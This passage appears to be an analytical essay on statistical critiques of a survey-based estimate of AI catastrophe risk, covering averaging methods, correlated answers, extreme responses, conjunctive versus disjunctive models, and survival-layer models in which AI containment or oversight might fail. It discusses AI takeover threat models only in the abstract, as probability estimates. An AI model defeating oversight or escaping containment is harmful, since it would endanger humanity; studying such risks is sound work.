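The player is in the same danger in every row, but the geometric mean of odds and the share of low-risk urns vary enormously. If we went further and sorted the possible worlds by whether the dangerous ball comes up, 90% of them would have no risk, and "we probably live in a low-risk world" would be true of any danger with a probability below 50%. We therefore learn little from Bates's claim about worlds below 3% until someone specifies what is already settled in each world and what is still open.

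The commenter used the urns to ask what safety work can achieve. If people can influence only the draw of the ball, they can do little good in the third row, because the choice of urn nearly settles the outcome. They can do the most good in that row if they can influence the choice of urn.

We can't tell from the survey which of these situations we are in. Suppose three quarters of experts think it almost impossible to build an aligned AI, and the rest think it easy. The difficulty may be a fact of nature that nobody can change. Or it may depend on whether anyone can build AGI or only developers rich enough to afford an alignment team, which governments could affect. The experts' numbers would be the same in both cases. Bates's advice to find out which world we live in fits the first case better than the second, where policy could help determine which world we get.

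Bates's distribution also measures disagreement between respondents, not how uncertain each of them is. Suppose all 42 respondents thought the chance at every step could be anything from 20% to 100%, and therefore answered 60%. Every resampled estimate would be 4.7%, with no spread, despite their doubts. The spread would be wide if each respondent were instead sure of a different number. An outsider who can't tell which respondents to trust may reasonably treat their disagreement as a rough guide to how uncertain to be. To learn how uncertain the respondents were, Bates would have had to ask each of them for a range at every step. He deliberately didn't, because he planned to generate the distributions by resampling.

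## Correlated answers, extreme answers and the chain of stages

Both averages of the resampled estimates, 1.6% and 9.65%, depend on Bates's decision to draw the answer at each step separately, as if a person's answer at one step were unrelated to their answer at the next. Some critics thought this was a worse problem than his choice of average.

### Mixing optimists with pessimists

A commenter illustrated the problem with two imaginary forecasters. Aida gives 10% at each of the six steps and Bjorn gives 99%, so her total is 0.0001% and his is about 94%. Someone who thinks one of them is right but has no idea which should put the risk at 47%. Bates's method instead chooses between their answers separately at each step. Bjorn then supplies all six answers in only one of 64 combinations, and the ordinary average of the products drops to about 2.6%.

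Mixing also makes low-risk worlds look far more common. Before mixing, Aida and Bjorn each had half the weight, so there was a 50% chance that the risk was above 90%. After mixing, 57 of the 64 combinations contain at least two of Aida's answers, so their risk is below 1%.

The 2.6% comes from using the average answer for the first step, 54.5%, for all six steps. This is too low because each step that happens should change how much weight we give Aida and Bjorn. If the first step happens, Bjorn, who expected it, becomes much more credible than Aida, who didn't. He should then get 9.9 times her weight, which raises the probability of the second step to about 91%. If the second step happens too, the probability of the third rises to 98%. Multiplying the six probabilities updated in this way gives 47%.

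For two steps, the general rule is

E[X × Y] = E[X] × E[Y] + Cov(X, Y)

where the covariance, Cov(X, Y), is positive if the people who answer high at one step tend to answer high at the other. In Bates's two-stage example, with 3% or 33% at each stage, the ordinary average of the products was 3.24%. If the two stages always match instead of being independent, the only possible products are 0.09% and 10.89%. The covariance adds 2.25 percentage points, and the average rises to 5.49%.

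In this example, the geometric mean of odds rises only from 1.01% to 1.04%, because it hardly depends on how the answers are paired. The objection therefore does limited damage to the 1.6% figure and much more to the 9.65% that many critics wanted to use instead.

### What the respondents' own chains give

Another commenter proposed a test of whether the answers were independent from step to step. If they were, multiplying each respondent's own six answers should give roughly the same distribution as mixing answers from different people. Bates multiplied each respondent's answers and reported the averages.

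| | Answers mixed across people | Each person's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| Ordinary average | 9.65% | 17.3% |

The ordinary average nearly doubles, to above the Future Fund's 15%. Froolow said correlation might be lowering his result by about 50%, but he didn't consider that a fatal problem given that the uncertainty spans orders of magnitude.

He warned that missing answers also affect the comparison. A spreadsheet that multiplies along a row usually skips blank cells, which treats them as answers of 100%. If that happened here, it made some people's products too high. But each respondent has only a 1/42 weight in the ordinary average, so blanks in one person's row could add at most 2.4 percentage points. The whole rise would require at least four such people.

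The low answers also suggest that some people were optimistic throughout their chains. By Bates's count, the 19 answers below 10% came from ten people. Five of them gave one such answer, two gave two, two gave three and one gave four. If the low answers had been scattered at random, we would expect about 0.3 people to give three or more, but three people did. About a quarter of the respondents had a low answer somewhere in their chain, whereas about 38% of the resampled estimates would have one when each stage is drawn separately.

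Bates called correlation "unquestionably the strongest argument" against applying his method to AI risk. He had already written in the essay that the method was very brittle when steps are correlated. For example, AGI might turn out to be a simulated human brain, in which case its arrival would be correlated with the ease of aligning it. But he knew of no strong theoretical reason to expect correlation between particular steps of Carlsmith's model, and he posted a table of the correlations between his respondents' answers. It showed more correlation than chance would produce, mostly involving the alignment step. The commenter who had invented Aida and Bjorn found the table fairly reassuring.

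Bates also relied on his four-step version of the chain, which had hardly changed the geometric mean. That check is inconclusive because he merged other pairs of steps and still drew the alignment answers separately.

One critic objected that the correlations should be between the logarithms of the answers, since the steps multiply. Answers of 1% and 5% look almost the same on an ordinary scale, but the first makes the product five times smaller. Plain probabilities are the right scale for the ordinary average, as the covariance rule shows, but logarithms are better for the spread of the products, and so for Bates's claim that most worlds have a risk below 3%. He reported only averages when he multiplied each person's own answers, so we don't know whether that claim still holds.

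Mixing can be defended if a respondent's general optimism or pessimism is mostly a reasoning error that we would like to remove. But if optimists and pessimists differ because they have different pictures of how AI will develop, mixing destroys information. We can't tell from the survey which explanation is right.

In October 2023, Jaime Sevilla commented on Schukraft's announcement of the contest winners. He defended the geometric mean of odds and said the core problem was the assumption of independence. He thought Bates should have calculated each forecaster's total first and then combined the totals, though he doubted that such a survey is strong evidence anyway. Ted Sanders, another entrant, had first attacked the average but came to agree that assuming independence was the greater error. He regretted that the argument over averages had taken up so much of the original discussion.

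Sevilla's advice to use the geometric mean of odds gives 2.3% for the products of people's answers to the separate steps and 23.2% for their direct answers about the whole catastrophe. If the same people answered both questions, their direct odds were on average about 13 times the odds implied by their own steps. This is a better test of consistency than Bates's, which used group averages, and the result is much less reassuring. Respondents may have given answers that were too low for the separate steps or too high for the whole catastrophe, or some may have read the questions differently.

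### A few very low answers

One commenter asked how much the result depended on extreme answers. Samotsvety, a group of skilled forecasters, had dropped the highest and lowest of its seven forecasts for each component of an estimate of nuclear risk. The commenter thought Bates had more reason to drop extreme answers, because some of his respondents might have thought little about AI, disliked the six steps or put little effort into the survey. Mixing different respondents' answers also spreads the influence of those who give extreme ones, because a person with extreme answers at three steps can affect three times as many resampled estimates as a person with only one.

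Bates dropped the top and bottom 10% of answers at every step and ran the simulation again. The geometric mean of odds rose from 1.6% to about 7%. The results still skewed towards low-risk worlds, but those with extremely low risk became much rarer. With 42 respondents, 10% is about four people at each end, so roughly four low answers per step account for most of the difference between 7% and the essay's headline figure.

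Froolow conceded that this was an important limitation he had "totally overlooked". After the trimming, only the answers about containment still spanned an order of magnitude, so the effect he had described no longer really applied. But he doubted that anyone knows the other five probabilities that precisely.

Another commenter thought that we more or less do. A convincing argument that any one of Carlsmith's conditional probabilities is below 10%, without raising the others, would probably have won the main prize, which suggests such low values are hard to defend. Bates answered with an example from cancer medicine. After a clinical trial, the best estimate may be that a new drug is 50% better than anything else on the market, while the 95% confidence interval still includes no improvement or even a substantially worse result. He thought it would be radical to claim that we know the probability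 of nearly every step of AI risk more precisely than that.

The comparison supports keeping a wide range at each step, but it gives little support to the 1.6%, because a wide interval around the drug's benefit doesn't by itself make the expected benefit smaller. It also doesn't show that the lowest answers in a forum survey mark the right lower limit. Sevilla suggested a milder treatment, pulling any answer outside the 5th to 95th percentiles back to the nearer of those limits. This would keep the optimists in the calculation but limit how far any one of them could lower the estimate.

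### Does catastrophe need six things to go wrong?

Other critics objected to the chain of stages itself. One commenter argued that a survey worsens the downward bias of a conjunctive model, because many people answer close to 50% when anything else feels overconfident, and many don't fully imagine that the earlier steps have already happened. The commenter thought the same survey about a disjunctive model would probably give a much higher risk, which would be just as misleading.

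Another commenter showed that even random answers can produce a low total. Six numbers drawn at random between 10% and 90% have an average product of about 1.6% (0.5⁶). If a survey asked instead about six things that must all go right for humanity to survive, the same random answers would give a 98.4% chance of catastrophe.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, used a political forecast to describe this danger. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. He gave each a 50% chance, which made the total about 2%. When Trump had passed the first four, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave him 74%. (He went on to win the nomination.) Yudkowsky identified three common errors:

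- People forget to assume that the earlier stages have happened, or underestimate how much their views would change if they had.
- They overlook other routes to the same outcome.
- They give middling probabilities at each stage, so that a long enough list can make anything look unlikely.

The first error is built into the resampling. Bates asked his respondents to assume that the earlier steps had happened, but he didn't give more weight to the people who had expected those steps, which the case of Aida and Bjorn shows is necessary. The third error would explain why multiplying each respondent's own answers for the steps gave a figure so far below their direct answer, though there are other possible explanations.

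Readers of Yudkowsky's post objected to the word "fallacy" because multiplying conditional probabilities is correct, and the label makes it easy to dismiss an estimate without finding a mistake in it. One recalled that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, used stages all the time. To refute Carlsmith or Bates, a critic still has to show which probability is too low or which route is missing.

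One critic of Bates's essay tried to do this. He argued that people will build powerful AI even without strong incentives, because it is interesting, just as they do dangerous research on viruses. He also argued that even if alignment is easy in principle, somebody will try a different design out of curiosity or because of a bad idea. He accepted containment as a real step, but thought avoiding disaster there would need several other things to go right, such as extreme resilience against destructive actors.

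Nate Soares (writing as So8res, 2022), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its pessimism about AI, had already applied the chain to survival instead of catastrophe in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*. He put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90% because so many things have to go right for humanity to survive. Conditions in the world must allow a careful developer enough time and a workable plan. Researchers must solve alignment before they have a dangerous system to learn from. The organisation that builds AGI must recognise a real solution, heed warning signs and keep the technology from leaking.

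He didn't assign probabilities to these conditions, and he accepted that they are correlated. A civilisation competent enough to meet one of them is more likely to meet the others, so the chance of survival is higher than the product of the separate chances. Suppose there are three conditions, each with a 50% chance of being met. If they are independent, humanity survives 12.5% of the time. If all three depend only on whether humanity proves competent, it survives 50% of the time. Correlation therefore lowers the risk in this model but raises it in Carlsmith's.

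A commenter called titotal complained that the argument leaves out the premise that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. That premise is close to the containment question, on which Bates's respondents differed widely. Rob Bensinger, who had helped to edit the post, defended it. He argued that humans are poor at scientific reasoning, and pointed out that AlphaGo Zero had surpassed the skill humans built up over 2,500 years of playing the board game Go after about three days of playing against itself.

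Bates responded to the structural criticism by saying that statisticians in his field don't classify models as conjunctive or disjunctive. He said a model should multiply probabilities where events must all happen and add them where there are separate routes. He asked critics who saw more routes to catastrophe than Carlsmith's chain includes to write them down with probabilities. He admitted that the risk of some AI catastrophe is substantially higher than 1.6%, but thought a richer model could even lower the estimated risk of loss of control, for example by assigning more probability to deliberate misuse.

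This is a fair demand, since nobody can test an argument that has no numbers the way people tested his. But the lack of a published rival doesn't make Carlsmith's structure right. One critic suggested collecting several models, asking people how plausible each one is, and averaging the models' results, weighted by those ratings.

### Letting alignment race catastrophe

Bates took up the structural question himself in 2023, in a second essay for Open Philanthropy's contest. Carlsmith's chain gives the probability that every step toward an AI catastrophe eventually happens. Bates asked whether something else might happen first. A nuclear war or an asteroid could destroy humanity before an AI does, or researchers could solve alignment so thoroughly that the danger disappears.

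He simulated thousands of races between these outcomes, with dates drawn from his 2022 survey. The median respondent expected catastrophe between 2054 and 2057 (depending on how he asked) and a solution to alignment in 2060, a few years too late. But in about 20% of the answers, alignment came strictly before catastrophe, and a model that uses only the medians ignores these. When Bates included the full range of dates, the risk of a loss-of-control catastrophe fell from 9.8% to 6.7%. The risk of other disasters rose slightly, so the chance that humanity does well rose by less than three percentage points.

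The 6.7% is a cut from about 9.8%, not from the 1.6% of the first essay. Bates started from 9.8% because he fixed the step probabilities at their ordinary averages. He explained that, for technical reasons, drawing them at random would have made no difference. This is true because the share of simulated races that end in catastrophe is an ordinary average.

In the race model, inventing AGI in 2070 instead of 2024 roughly halved the risk, because researchers had longer to work on alignment. Bates acknowledged that he had treated alignment as a single event that removes all danger, and that real progress would probably come in several steps. If he drew the dates for alignment and catastrophe from different people's estimates, the model also has the independence problem of his first essay, because someone who expects fast progress in AI may expect both events early.

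### Starting from survival

In *AI Survival Stories* (*Philosophy of AI*), Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne estimate the risk by considering four ways humanity might survive, which they treat as layers of safety. In a technical plateau, scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. In a cultural plateau, humanity prevents this by banning the research. If neither plateau happens, powerful systems might have goals that leave us alone (alignment), or we might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones (oversight).

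Each layer's probability of success is conditional on the earlier layers having failed, and humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. The table shows five illustrative sets of beliefs.

| View | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
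| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 66% |

The paper starts from survival, but its model is conjunctive like Carlsmith's, because catastrophe requires all four layers to fail. One success is therefore enough for survival, whereas So8res thinks survival needs many. Someone who answers 50% to every question gets a 6.25% chance of catastrophe from the four layers and 1.6% from a six-step chain, so the number of steps still affects the result.

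Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is significant, say at least 5%, because they see serious obstacles to every survival story and consider the strong optimist's numbers unreasonable. Four equally reliable layers would bring the risk down to Bates's 1.6% only if each worked about 64% of the time after the previous ones had failed. The two estimates measure different things, however. Cappelen and colleagues look thousands of years ahead, include misuse by terrorists, and also count near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy as destruction.

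The paper's treatment of uncertainty shows again how much correlation matters. Someone who gives each of the four layers between a 5% and a 25% chance of success gets a risk between 32% and 81%. (The paper gives the lower figure as 24%, but 0.75⁴ is 32%.) The risk reaches the ends of that range only when all four layers are at their strongest or all four are at their weakest. If the layers varied independently, with every value in the range equally likely, most results would be much closer to 52%.
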